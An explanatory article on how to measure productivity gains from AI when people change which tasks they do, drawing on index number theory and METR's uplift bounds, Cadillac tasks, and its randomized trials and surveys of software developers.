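# Measuring AI productivity gains when AI changes the tasks people do and the things they produce

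## How productivity is measured when the mix of outputs changes

Productivity is the quantity of output that a person, firm or economy produces from a given quantity of inputs, such as hours of work. Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) often report its effect as an uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies productivity. An uplift of 1.5x is a 50% gain. This factor is easy to calculate when people keep making the same product. For example, a bakery that made 100 loaves an hour with its old oven and makes 120 with a new one is 1.2 times as productive.

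People who start to use AI often change what they produce. AI speeds up some of their tasks much more than others, so they divide their time differently, and some begin to produce things they never produced before. Comparing the two periods requires a method for adding unlike things together, and the measured gain depends on the method chosen. Index number theory is the branch of economics that deals with this problem, mostly to measure inflation. Its basic device is a fixed basket of goods priced at two dates, which *Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert, 2023) traces back to the Middle Ages.

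### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Official statisticians define productivity as the ratio of the volume of output to the volume of inputs, which is close to the wording in *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). "Volume" means quantity with price changes taken out. Productivity measures differ mainly in which inputs they count.

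Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. It is fairly simple to calculate, and it matters for living standards because income per head depends heavily on it. Output per hour rises when an employer buys better machines, even if nobody works harder or knows more. The OECD cautions against treating it as a measure of technical change or of workers' own abilities.

Total factor productivity (also "multifactor productivity") is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. In American private business outside farming, capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1% in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Combined inputs grew by 1.7% and output by 2.6%, so total factor productivity grew by 0.8% after rounding. Labour productivity grew by 2.2%. The Bureau attributes 0.9 percentage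 points of that to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to a more educated and experienced workforce, and 0.8 to total factor productivity. Labour productivity was still growing at about the same pace in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not account for. It reflects new technology, economies of scale, changes in how fully factories are used, and errors in the data. If statisticians overstate output growth by one percentage point, they overstate the growth of both labor productivity and total factor productivity by one point.

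Purchased inputs can also distort productivity figures. If a firm dismisses its bookkeepers and buys the same bookkeeping from a supplier, its sales are unchanged but its own staff work fewer hours. Sales per hour rise, though nobody has become more efficient. Statisticians therefore often use value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. When the firm outsources, its value added falls along with its hours, so value added per hour changes much less. The Bureau's output figures above measure value added.

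### Why real output is spending divided by a price index

Within one factory, a manager can measure output in physical units, such as cars per day. This fails as soon as there are two products, because nobody can add cars to haircuts. Money gives them a common unit: a $30,000 car counts for as much as a thousand $30 haircuts. But money values also rise when prices rise. Economists call the sum of money spent in a year nominal output. To get real output, they divide nominal output by a price index, a single number for the change in many prices:

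growth factor of real output = growth factor of spending ÷ price index

If spending rises by 6% and the price index by 4%, real output has risen by about 1.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 = 1.019). A price index used this way is called a deflator. Statisticians rarely count quantities directly, so in practice, as the OECD points out, measuring the volume of output means constructing a price index. The choice of index therefore largely determines the productivity figure.

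In some services, market prices are hard to observe, so statistical offices have sometimes estimated output from the number of people employed. Measured labour productivity growth is then zero by construction, or equal to whatever rate the statisticians assumed.

### One set of prices, two baskets

Suppose an economy produces only coffee and tea, and people work the same total number of hours in year 1 and year 2. Between the two years, the price of coffee doubles and the price of tea stays the same.

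| | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Quantity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | $2 | 10 kg | $4 | 7 kg |
| Tea | $2 | 10 kg | $2 | 14 kg |
| Total spending | | $40 | | $56 |

How much have prices risen? The Laspeyres index prices the year-1 basket in both years. Ten kilos of each cost $40 in year 1 and $60 in year 2, so the index is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.50, a rise of 50%. The Paasche index prices the year-2 basket in both years. Seven kilos of coffee and 14 of tea cost $56 in year 2 and would have cost $42 in year 1, so the index is 56 ÷ 42 = 1.33, a rise of 33%. With p for prices, q for quantities and a subscript for the year, the formulas are:

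Laspeyres = Σp₂q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₁

Paasche = Σp₂q₂ ÷ Σp₁q₂

Both calculations use the same prices. The answers differ because coffee makes up half the weight of the year-1 basket but only a third of the year-2 basket.

In this example, the choice of basket determines whether measured productivity rises or falls. Spending rose by 40%, from $40 to $56. Dividing 1.40 by the Laspeyres index gives 0.93, so real output and output per hour both fell by 7%. Dividing by the Paasche index gives 1.05, so both rose by 5%.

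Diewert argues that the two baskets are equally representative of the two years, so it may make sense to average the two indexes. The Fisher index is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here it is 1.41, and real output falls by 1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates its output measure with Fisher indexes, linked year by year to keep the baskets recent.

The coffee example exaggerates the effect, since a price seldom doubles in a year while others stay the same, but the effect also appears with less extreme numbers. In an OECD example with two industries, productivity growth in one of them is 3.3% with a Törnqvist index, whose weights are an average of both periods' shares, and 2.3% with a Laspeyres index.

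### Substitution and Konüs's true index

An average gives a figure between the two results but doesn't define the right answer. For that, economists needed a definition of the cost of living that doesn't depend on any particular basket. The Soviet economist A. A. Konüs supplied one in a 1924 paper, but most economists outside the Soviet Union couldn't read it until Econometrica published an English translation in 1939.

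Konüs held the standard of living fixed and let the basket change. His true index is the least a household must spend at the new prices to reach a given standard of living, divided by the least it must spend at the old prices to reach the same standard. Diewert's *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021) explains that, measured against this index, the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes err in opposite directions, both because buyers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap.

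With $60 in year 2, a household could buy its year-1 basket again and be exactly as well off as in year 1. But it could reach the same standard of living for less by replacing some coffee, which is now expensive, with tea. The Laspeyres index leaves out this saving, so it overstates the rise in the cost of living. The Paasche index understates the rise because it divides by $42, the year-1 cost of the year-2 basket, which is too large. That basket suits a year in which coffee is expensive. At year-1 prices, the household could have matched its year-2 standard of living for less than $42 by buying more coffee and less tea.

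To calculate the true index exactly from the table, we need an assumption about the household's tastes. Suppose its standard of living depends on the quantity of coffee multiplied by the quantity of tea. In year 1 that product is 10 × 10 = 100. At year-2 prices, the household can reach 100 most cheaply by buying about 7.07 kg of coffee and 14.14 kg of tea, for $56.57. The true index is therefore 56.57 ÷ 40 = 1.41. This is between the Paasche index of 1.33 and the Laspeyres index of 1.50, and for these tastes it equals the Fisher index.

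The Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the true index at the old standard of living, and the Paasche index is a lower limit on the true index at the new one. These two true indexes differ unless preferences are homothetic, which means that households would buy everything in the same proportions if they became richer while prices stayed the same. Real households change their spending patterns as their incomes grow, but Diewert thinks the assumption is probably tolerable for narrow groups of products. Konüs proved that, even without this assumption, the true index at some standard of living between the old and the new lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures. If those two figures are close together, an average of them is a good approximation of that index whatever the household's tastes.

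A more basic objection is that households may not have consistent preferences, let alone find the cheapest way to satisfy them. Diewert concedes much of this, but replies that people do buy more of a product when its price drops, and that the theory puts this behaviour into a form statisticians can use. The argument also assumes that tastes stay the same. If the household had stopped liking coffee, the change in its basket would not show how it copes with high coffee prices. Diewert gives the Covid pandemic as a case where tastes surely changed. There are then two equally valid true indexes, one for the old tastes and one for the new.

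The theory applies to anything scarce that people divide among competing uses. In *Formal Uplift*, a paper from the AI evaluation group METR, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) apply the same upper and lower limits to working time, using hours per task in place of prices.

### Elasticity of substitution

The gap between the two indexes depends on how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the quantity bought of one good falls relative to another when the first good's relative price rises by 1%, with the standard of living held fixed.

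Left and right shoes have an elasticity of 0. If left shoes doubled in price, people would still buy one of each, so the basket would not change. The coffee and tea in the table have an elasticity of 1. When the relative price of coffee doubles, the quantity of coffee relative to tea halves, so coffee makes up half of all spending in both years. Two brands of table salt would have an elasticity well above 1. If one brand doubled in price, most buyers would switch to the other, and the more expensive brand's share of spending would shrink.

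The same price change can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Suppose that buyers spend half their money on each of two goods and that one of them doubles in price. If the elasticity, σ, is the same at all prices, the true index follows from the old spending shares, s, and the ratios of new to old prices, r:

true index = (Σ s × r^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0, the cost of living rises by 50%, the same as the Laspeyres index. With an elasticity of 1, it rises by 41% (the formula is undefined at exactly 1, but its value approaches this figure). With an elasticity of 3, it rises by 26%, while the Laspeyres index still rises by 50%, because it depends only on the old basket, and the Paasche index rises by 11%.

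Konüs had seen part of this by 1926, in a paper with the mathematician S. S. Byushgens that Diewert and Zelenyuk translated into English (*On the problem of the purchasing power of money*, 2023). A fixed-basket index is exact if people buy goods in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0. If they spend fixed shares of their money on each good, the elasticity is 1 and a geometric average of price changes is exact. Real spending fell between these two cases in one test, by Shapiro and Wilcox, which Diewert cites. They found that an elasticity of 0.7 best matched American consumer prices from 1986 to 1995.

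### Where the theory runs into difficulty

The coffee and tea example is a simple case because the same two goods, of unchanged quality, are on sale in both years. Only the mix changes, and even that was enough to turn a fall in productivity into a rise. Often a product in the new basket has no earlier price. If shops first stocked DVD players in year 2, there is no year-1 price to put into either formula. Products also change in quality, so a computer sold at last year's price may be much faster, which is in effect a price cut. The OECD treats new and improved products as lying along one continuum, from an existing car in an extra colour, through a more powerful computer, to something like the first mobile phone. AI raises all of these problems at once. People who use it spend their hours on different tasks, including some they hardly attempted before. They use chatbots and coding agents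 that did not exist a few years earlier and so had no price, and the companies behind those services keep replacing them with better ones.

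## A software engineer's day under three definitions of uplift

An engineer with eight hours to fill is much like a household with $60 to spend. The hours that one unit of a task takes, its time cost, act as its price. When AI speeds up some tasks but not others, relative prices change and the engineer rearranges the day. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished three ways to measure the resulting gain, and Cunningham and Whitfill supplied the mathematics.

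In their model, a worker has T hours to divide among several tasks. Each unit of a task takes t hours, and the worker completes x units. The worker picks the quantities that produce the most value, which can mean profit, research papers or anything else the worker is after, and uses up all the available time. AI lowers some time costs and raises none. With a subscript 0 for the situation before AI and 1 for the situation with it, the three measures are:

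Old-task uplift = Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀

New-task uplift = Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁

Value uplift = value of x₁ ÷ value of x₀

Old-task uplift is how many times faster the engineer could now do the work of a typical day from before AI. New-task uplift is how many times longer the work of a typical current day would take without AI. The "new tasks" are everything the engineer does on that day, including documents still written by hand. Value uplift compares the value of the two days when the engineer is free to choose what to work on in each.

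Old-task uplift is 1 divided by a Laspeyres index of time costs, and new-task uplift is 1 divided by a Paasche index. Old-task uplift is therefore too low, for the same reason that the Laspeyres index was too high. New-task uplift is too high, because it assumes that without AI the engineer would have slogged through a list of tasks that only makes sense with AI. METR's ranking is:

old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift

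### Pull requests become twice as fast

METR's engineer writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work.

| | Hours each, before AI | Number, before AI | Hours each, with AI | Number, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
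| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

The old tasks took 8 hours. With AI they would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours, so old-task uplift is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x, or +33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so new-task uplift is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5x, or +50%.

Value uplift depends on what the engineer's output is worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which matches the tastes of the coffee and tea household. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) = 5.66, so value uplift is 1.41x, or +41%. Under this formula, the engineer does best by splitting the hours equally between the two tasks. For example, three documents and ten pull requests would also fill the new day, but they would be worth only 5.48.

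Many kinds of work have no natural unit of value. For these, Cunningham and Whitfill measure value uplift in time, as the hours the engineer would need without AI to reach some level of value, divided by the hours needed with AI. Without AI, the engineer would need 11.3 hours instead of 8 to match the value of the new day, writing 5.66 of each. With AI, matching the value of the old day would take 5.66 hours instead of 8. Both ratios are again 1.41. They agree because the square-root formula has constant returns, meaning that doubling every output exactly doubles the total value.

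### Why value uplift lies between the other two

The proof needs only constant returns and an engineer who chooses well. The lower bound comes from an option that AI opens up.

1. With AI, the old tasks take 6 hours.
2. The engineer could fill the day with more of the same mix, doing 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 times as much of everything. By constant returns, that day would be worth 1.33 times the old one.
3. The engineer chose a different mix, four documents and eight pull requests. A sensible engineer would do this only if it were worth at least as much. Value uplift is therefore at least 1.33.

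The upper bound comes from an option that the engineer had before AI and passed over.

1. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours.
2. Two thirds of them, 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, would have fitted into an 8-hour day. By constant returns, they would have been worth two thirds of the new day.
3. Before AI, the engineer wrote four of each instead. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, and value uplift is at most 1.5.

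Nobody finishes a third of a pull request, of course, but the fractions do no harm if one thinks of averages over a month. The same argument works for any number of tasks. The 6 hours become Σt₁x₀ and the 12 become Σt₀x₁:

value of x₁ ≥ (T ÷ Σt₁x₀) × value of x₀

value of x₀ ≥ (T ÷ Σt₀x₁) × value of x₁

The worker uses all the available time in both situations, so T equals both Σt₀x₀ and Σt₁x₁. The first bracket is therefore the old-task uplift, and the second is 1 divided by the new-task uplift. The proof doesn't use the square-root formula, so an analyst can use the bounds without knowing what the engineer's work is worth.

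### Pull requests become five times as fast

In METR's more extreme example, a document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Under the same value formula, the engineer again spends four hours on each type of work. The engineer therefore produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

The old tasks would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours, so old-task uplift is 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67x (+67%). The new tasks would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, so new-task uplift is 24 ÷ 8 = 3x (+200%). Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of 2.24x (+124%). The gap between the bounds is 133 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first example.

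It keeps growing as pull requests get faster:

| Speedup on pull requests | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x | 5.50x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10.0x | 50.5x |

Old-task uplift can never reach 2x here, because the four documents still take four hours no matter how fast the code is written. New-task uplift has no upper limit, because the engineer spends half of the new day on pull requests, and each improvement in AI increases the hours that work would have taken by hand.

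The three measures differ because AI speeds up pull requests and documents by different amounts. If AI had also made documents five times as fast, all three measures would be 5x. The measures would also be equal, at the old-task figure, if the engineer needed exactly one document for every pull request and so could not substitute one for the other.

### Bounds from time shares

Few employers count completed tasks, but many have a rough idea of how their staff divide their time. In January 2026 Cunningham rewrote the bounds in those terms. Let m be the speedup on a task, s₀ the share of the day it took before AI and s₁ the share it takes now. Then:

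Old-task uplift = 1 ÷ Σ(s₀ ÷ m)

New-task uplift = Σ(s₁ × m)

These definitions are easy to confuse. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings at 1x, for a total uplift of 2.5x. That figure uses the new-task formula, ½ × 4 + ½ × 1, so it is an upper bound. If coding had taken half the day before AI, the same 4x speedup would give an old-task uplift of 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 4 + ½) = 1.6x, a lower bound. "4x on half of my work" could mean either figure, depending on whether coding takes half the day with AI or took half the day before it.

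An analyst who lacks one set of shares can use the speedups themselves to bound value uplift. If AI made every task five times as fast, the engineer would produce exactly five times as much, so value uplift can't exceed 5x when only some tasks become that much faster and the rest speed up less. By the same reasoning, it can't be below the smallest speedup. The last column applies Cunningham's bounds to the example in which pull requests become five times as fast.

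| Known besides the speedups | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Smallest m | Largest m | 1x to 5x |
| Time shares before AI | 1 ÷ Σ(s₀ ÷ m) | Largest m | 1.67x to 5x |
| Time shares with AI | Smallest m | Σ(s₁ × m) | 1x to 3x |
| Both | 1 ÷ Σ(s₀ ÷ m) | Σ(s₁ × m) | 1.67x to 3x |

The lower bound depends on the share of time the engineer spent on each task before AI, which is hard to measure after the fact. Without this data, an analyst can't rule out that the engineer has gained almost nothing.

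### The Törnqvist average and the two-task formula

A range of 1.67x to 3x is too wide for many purposes. Cunningham offers two ways to get a single number from the same data.

One is to imagine AI improving in very small steps. At each step, the percentage gain in value is the percentage speedup on a task times the share of the day it takes at that moment. (This is the idea behind Hulten's theorem, which economists use for whole economies.) Adding up the steps exactly would require the time share at every point along the way. The Törnqvist approximation uses the average of the first and last shares instead:

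ln(value uplift) ≈ Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln m

Suppose an engineer spent 10% of the day on pull requests before AI and spends 36% on them now that AI makes that work five times as fast. The average share is 23%, and the approximation gives 5^0.23, or about 1.44x. The bounds are 1.09x and 2.43x.

The other way is to assume that the elasticity of substitution between the sped-up task and everything else, σ, is the same at every time cost. This is the CES assumption. If s is the sped-up task's time share before AI and nothing else gets faster, then:

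value uplift = ((1 − s) + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

This is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for the true price index, with 1 ÷ m as the ratio of new to old prices. At an elasticity of 0, it equals the old-task uplift. As the elasticity approaches 1, it approaches m^s. For very high elasticities it approaches m, because the engineer does only the faster task.

Cunningham shows how to find the elasticity from the change in time shares. Under the CES assumption, AI multiplies the odds s ÷ (1 − s) by m^(σ−1). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

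σ = 1 + (ln odds with AI − ln odds before AI) ÷ ln m

As with spending, a constant share of time means an elasticity of 1. When the engineer's share rose from 10% to 36%, the ratio of time on the task to time on everything else rose from 1:9 to 5:9, a factor of five, the same as the speedup. The elasticity is therefore 1 + ln 5 ÷ ln 5 = 2, and value uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.40x, close to the Törnqvist figure of 1.44x.

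How much the elasticity matters depends on the size of the speedup. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculated the gain for several cases. A 10% speedup on half of the day is worth between 4.8% and 5.0% for any elasticity from 0 to 2. For a 5x speedup on 10% of the day, the answers are much further apart, and they also depend on when someone measured the 10%:

| Elasticity | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
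|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| ½ | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

The two columns move in opposite directions as elasticity rises. If the share was 10% before AI, a high elasticity means the engineer can spend more time on the task that AI speeds up. If the share is 10% now, a high elasticity means it was only about 2% before AI, so the task can't have mattered much to the engineer.

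### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks that people would otherwise not do. By analogy, if a Cadillac suddenly cost the same as a Toyota, many Toyota drivers would switch. Each would own a car that used to cost far more, but none would have gained the full difference in price. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it faster.

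Suppose a data dashboard would take an engineer ten hours to build by hand and takes 15 minutes with AI. The engineer would give up at most an hour of ordinary work to have one, so before AI the engineer didn't build it. Now the engineer spends 15 minutes of the day building one dashboard and the other 7.75 hours on ordinary work, which AI doesn't speed up.

- Old-task uplift is 1x, since nothing the engineer used to do has become faster.
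- New-task uplift is (7.75 + 10) ÷ 8 = 2.2x.
- Value uplift is (7.75 + 1) ÷ 8 = 1.09x.

If the dashboard would have taken 100 hours by hand, new-task uplift would be 13x and value uplift would still be 1.09x. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that the upper bound can overstate the gain by any factor when the earlier quantity was close to zero, so the bound is still valid in such cases but uninformative.

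Their explanation uses a demand curve, which shows how many units of a task a worker would do depending on how long each takes. Take an engineer who writes one pull request a week when each takes five hours. A second would become worth writing if each took four hours, a third at three hours and a fourth at two. AI then cuts the time to one hour. The first pull request now takes four fewer hours. The second was worth four hours of the engineer's time and takes one, a gain of three, and the third and fourth bring gains of two and one. The total gain is ten hours. Counting only the old pull request gives four hours, and crediting all four with the full saving gives 16. For a Cadillac task, the demand curve stays near zero until the time required is very low, so counting only old tasks shows no gain, while crediting every new task with the full saving includes hours the worker would never have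 spent on it.

One of the two METR researchers had this experience with personal apps. Earlier AI tools had not made them worth the effort, but the researcher began making them once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months then took minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill take the earlier lack of apps as a sign that their value was low relative to the effort of making them. That seems right, but it only shows that an app was worth less than months of work, which is consistent with a wide range of values.

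Kwa (2026), also of METR but giving a personal view, adds a lower limit. Colleagues there have used AI to draw a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Most of them get a speedup of less than 25x on this work. Since they choose to spend the time, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 1/25, or 0.04, of an hour of the core code they would otherwise write. The true figure is somewhere between 0.04 and 1. Time records can't narrow that range because they don't show the longest time the person would have been willing to spend, which is the equivalent in time of what economists call a reservation price.

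Such tasks seem to be common. In January 2026 METR examined 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used a language model to estimate how long each piece of work would have taken by hand, and the ratio of that estimate to the time actually spent ranged from about 1.5x to 13x per person. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their real uplift. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, making up about 47% of the estimated time without AI, would not have existed without it. METR also reports that Anthropic's own staff put such work at 27% of what they did with Claude. Eight pull requests from one person are very weak evidence, but the two figures suggest that the problem affects a sizeable part of AI-assisted work. It would also help explain why technical workers in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median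 speed gain of 3x but a median value gain of only 1.4x to 2x.

The CES formula is also risky for these tasks. Cunningham describes using ChatGPT for five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. New-task uplift is about 2x, as if the day had doubled. If Cunningham also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, the elasticity is 1 and the formula gives a gain of about 5%. If the earlier time was half a minute, the elasticity is 1.5 and the gain is 2%. Hardly anyone could say which was true. If Cunningham spent no time on reviews before AI, the odds before AI are zero and the elasticity formula breaks down.

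A constant elasticity also describes people's behavior poorly when costs fall this far. Cunningham imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts gold's price by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so the earlier shares imply a negligible gain. If they later spend 1% of their income on it, the later shares imply that real income has doubled, since the same gold used to cost as much as everything they earned. Gold would start to replace steel and bronze only once it was very cheap, so data from today's prices can't show how much people would switch. Similar jumps occur when each new piece of work takes a fixed time to set up, such as 15 minutes. In that case Cunningham considers the bounds more reliable than the smooth formulas.

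Cunningham suggests instead asking people to list their possible tasks and mark which they would do if they had AI and which they would do if they didn't. Researchers could also add an artificial delay to each task, such as several minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and see which ones people drop. If someone drops the dashboard when it takes an extra five minutes, researchers learn roughly how much it is worth to that person. Varying the delay would trace out the demand curve, at least for task times not too far above today's.

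### When the bounds fail

The proof of the lower bound assumes that the engineer uses AI sensibly now. Kwa doubts this, because writing code with AI is fun and people may do too much of it. In the example where pull requests become twice as fast, suppose the engineer writes two documents and twelve pull requests. The day is then worth √24 = 4.9, an uplift of 1.22x, below the supposed minimum of 1.33x. The proof of the upper bound assumes that the engineer divided their time well before AI. Someone who used to write seven documents and one pull request a day because coding by hand was tedious, and who now writes four documents and eight pull requests, has a value uplift of 2.1x, above the supposed maximum of 1.5x.

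Not every such departure is a mistake. METR notes that people may use AI today to learn what it can do, in which case part of the value of the day's work comes later. Employers also set incentives that differ from the value an analyst wants to measure. An engineer whose manager counts pull requests will write more of them, and the bounds then apply to the gain in what the manager rewards.

Engineers also choose tasks based on the speedup they think AI gives them, which can be far from the real one. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Suppose AI makes a pull request take a quarter longer, so that m is 0.8, but the engineer thinks it saves time and raises coding from half of the day to three quarters. Old-task uplift is then 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.8) = 0.89x. New-task uplift is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85x, which is now the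 lower of the two.

The exact condition for a reversal follows from an identity that Diewert (2021) gives in a draft chapter for the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025). The Paasche index equals the Laspeyres index plus a term with the same sign as the covariance between price changes and quantity changes, weighted by the earlier spending shares. Ordinary substitution makes the covariance negative, so the Paasche index is lower than the Laspeyres index. When the prices are time costs, this means new-task uplift is higher than old-task uplift. If people instead expand the tasks that AI speeds up least, the covariance is positive and old-task uplift is higher. The identity doesn't assume that people choose their tasks well.

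Old-task uplift can exceed new-task uplift even for an engineer who chooses tasks sensibly, if returns are not constant. Suppose a team needs four pull requests a day and has no use for a fifth, but it can always use another document. Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. Once pull requests take half an hour, the engineer still writes four and uses the two spare hours to write six documents instead of four. Old-task uplift is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x and new-task uplift is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25x. Both are correct values of the time-based uplift, the first for reaching the old standard of output and the second for reaching the new one. Either index can be the larger in such cases, as Diewert allows for household budgets.

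Diminishing returns can cause a milder problem even when the best mix of tasks never changes. If twice as much of everything is worth only 1.5 times as much, the direct ratio of values can fall below old-task uplift. The time-based measure still lies between the bounds, so it is safer when an employer runs out of useful work to assign.

The results also depend on how the day is divided into tasks. Economists have no standard way to do this, and one heading in Cunningham's draft is "Tasks are fake." Suppose an engineer spent half of each day coding before AI, all of it on difficult features that AI speeds up by 1.25x. Coding still takes half the day, but half of that time now goes to small scripts that AI speeds up by 10x. An analyst who treats coding as one task will record an average speedup of 5.6x on current work and no change in coding's share of the day. Applying 5.6x to the old coding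 time gives an old-task uplift of 1.70x. The correct figure is 1.11x, because the old coding was all features. The analyst would take 1.70x as a lower bound on the value uplift, but it may well exceed the true value uplift. Finer categories reduce this error but create more tasks on which the engineer spent no time before AI.

Finally, in the model an engineer does one thing at a time, so the times spent on the tasks add up to the length of the day. Of the seven METR staff, the one with the highest time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR counted each ten-minute window once per person, however many sessions were open in it. That gives a sensible total for the day, but no obvious way to work out how many of the person's minutes went to any one task.

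## Trials and surveys of software developers

To calculate uplift, an analyst needs to know how long each task takes with and without AI. Nobody can measure both for the same piece of work, because a developer who has already fixed a bug will fix it faster the second time. Researchers can instead randomly assign tasks or people to work with or without AI and compare the averages, or they can ask workers to estimate. METR has done both with software developers and got very different results from the two methods.

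### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers who contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour.

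The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is an uplift of 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

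The developers could tell which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time those tasks took. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an interview on the Complex Systems podcast, Becker concluded that self-reported speedups are unreliable, though a trial this small can't show that they are always too high.

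Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
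- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers warned that results could be quite different for new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if the effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of repeat trials would find between a 55% fall in task time and a 193% rise. The trial is good evidence that these 16 people misjudged their own speed, but much weaker evidence about developers in general, even in early 2025.

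### The late-2025 trial

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The table uses the same calculation as above to convert each change in task time into an uplift.

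| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but that their data were only very weak evidence of how much.

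METR worried most about who took part, because more developers now said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who declined were right about how much AI helped them, the trial understates the speedup. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

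Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speedup too small.

METR (2026) considered several other problems less severe and didn't give a direction for most of them:

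- **Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on work that turns out to be slow by hand, the remaining tasks look quicker than they should, and the measured speedup is again too small. Adjusting for forecast times corrects this only if the developer saw the difficulty coming.
- **Several jobs at once.** Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to report the time a task took. Someone who counts the whole run overstates the time with AI, which makes the speedup look too small. Someone who counts only the minutes spent typing instructions, and forgets the checking, makes it look too large.
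- **Quality.** Some developers produced different code, tests or documentation for the same task depending on whether they had AI. If they used AI to write extra tests, the trial understates the gain. If the AI-assisted code was worse, it overstates the gain. In the early-2025 trial, quality had been similar in both conditions.
- **Kinds of task.** Some developers had begun to choose work that suits agents. The time saved on such work can overstate the gain in value.

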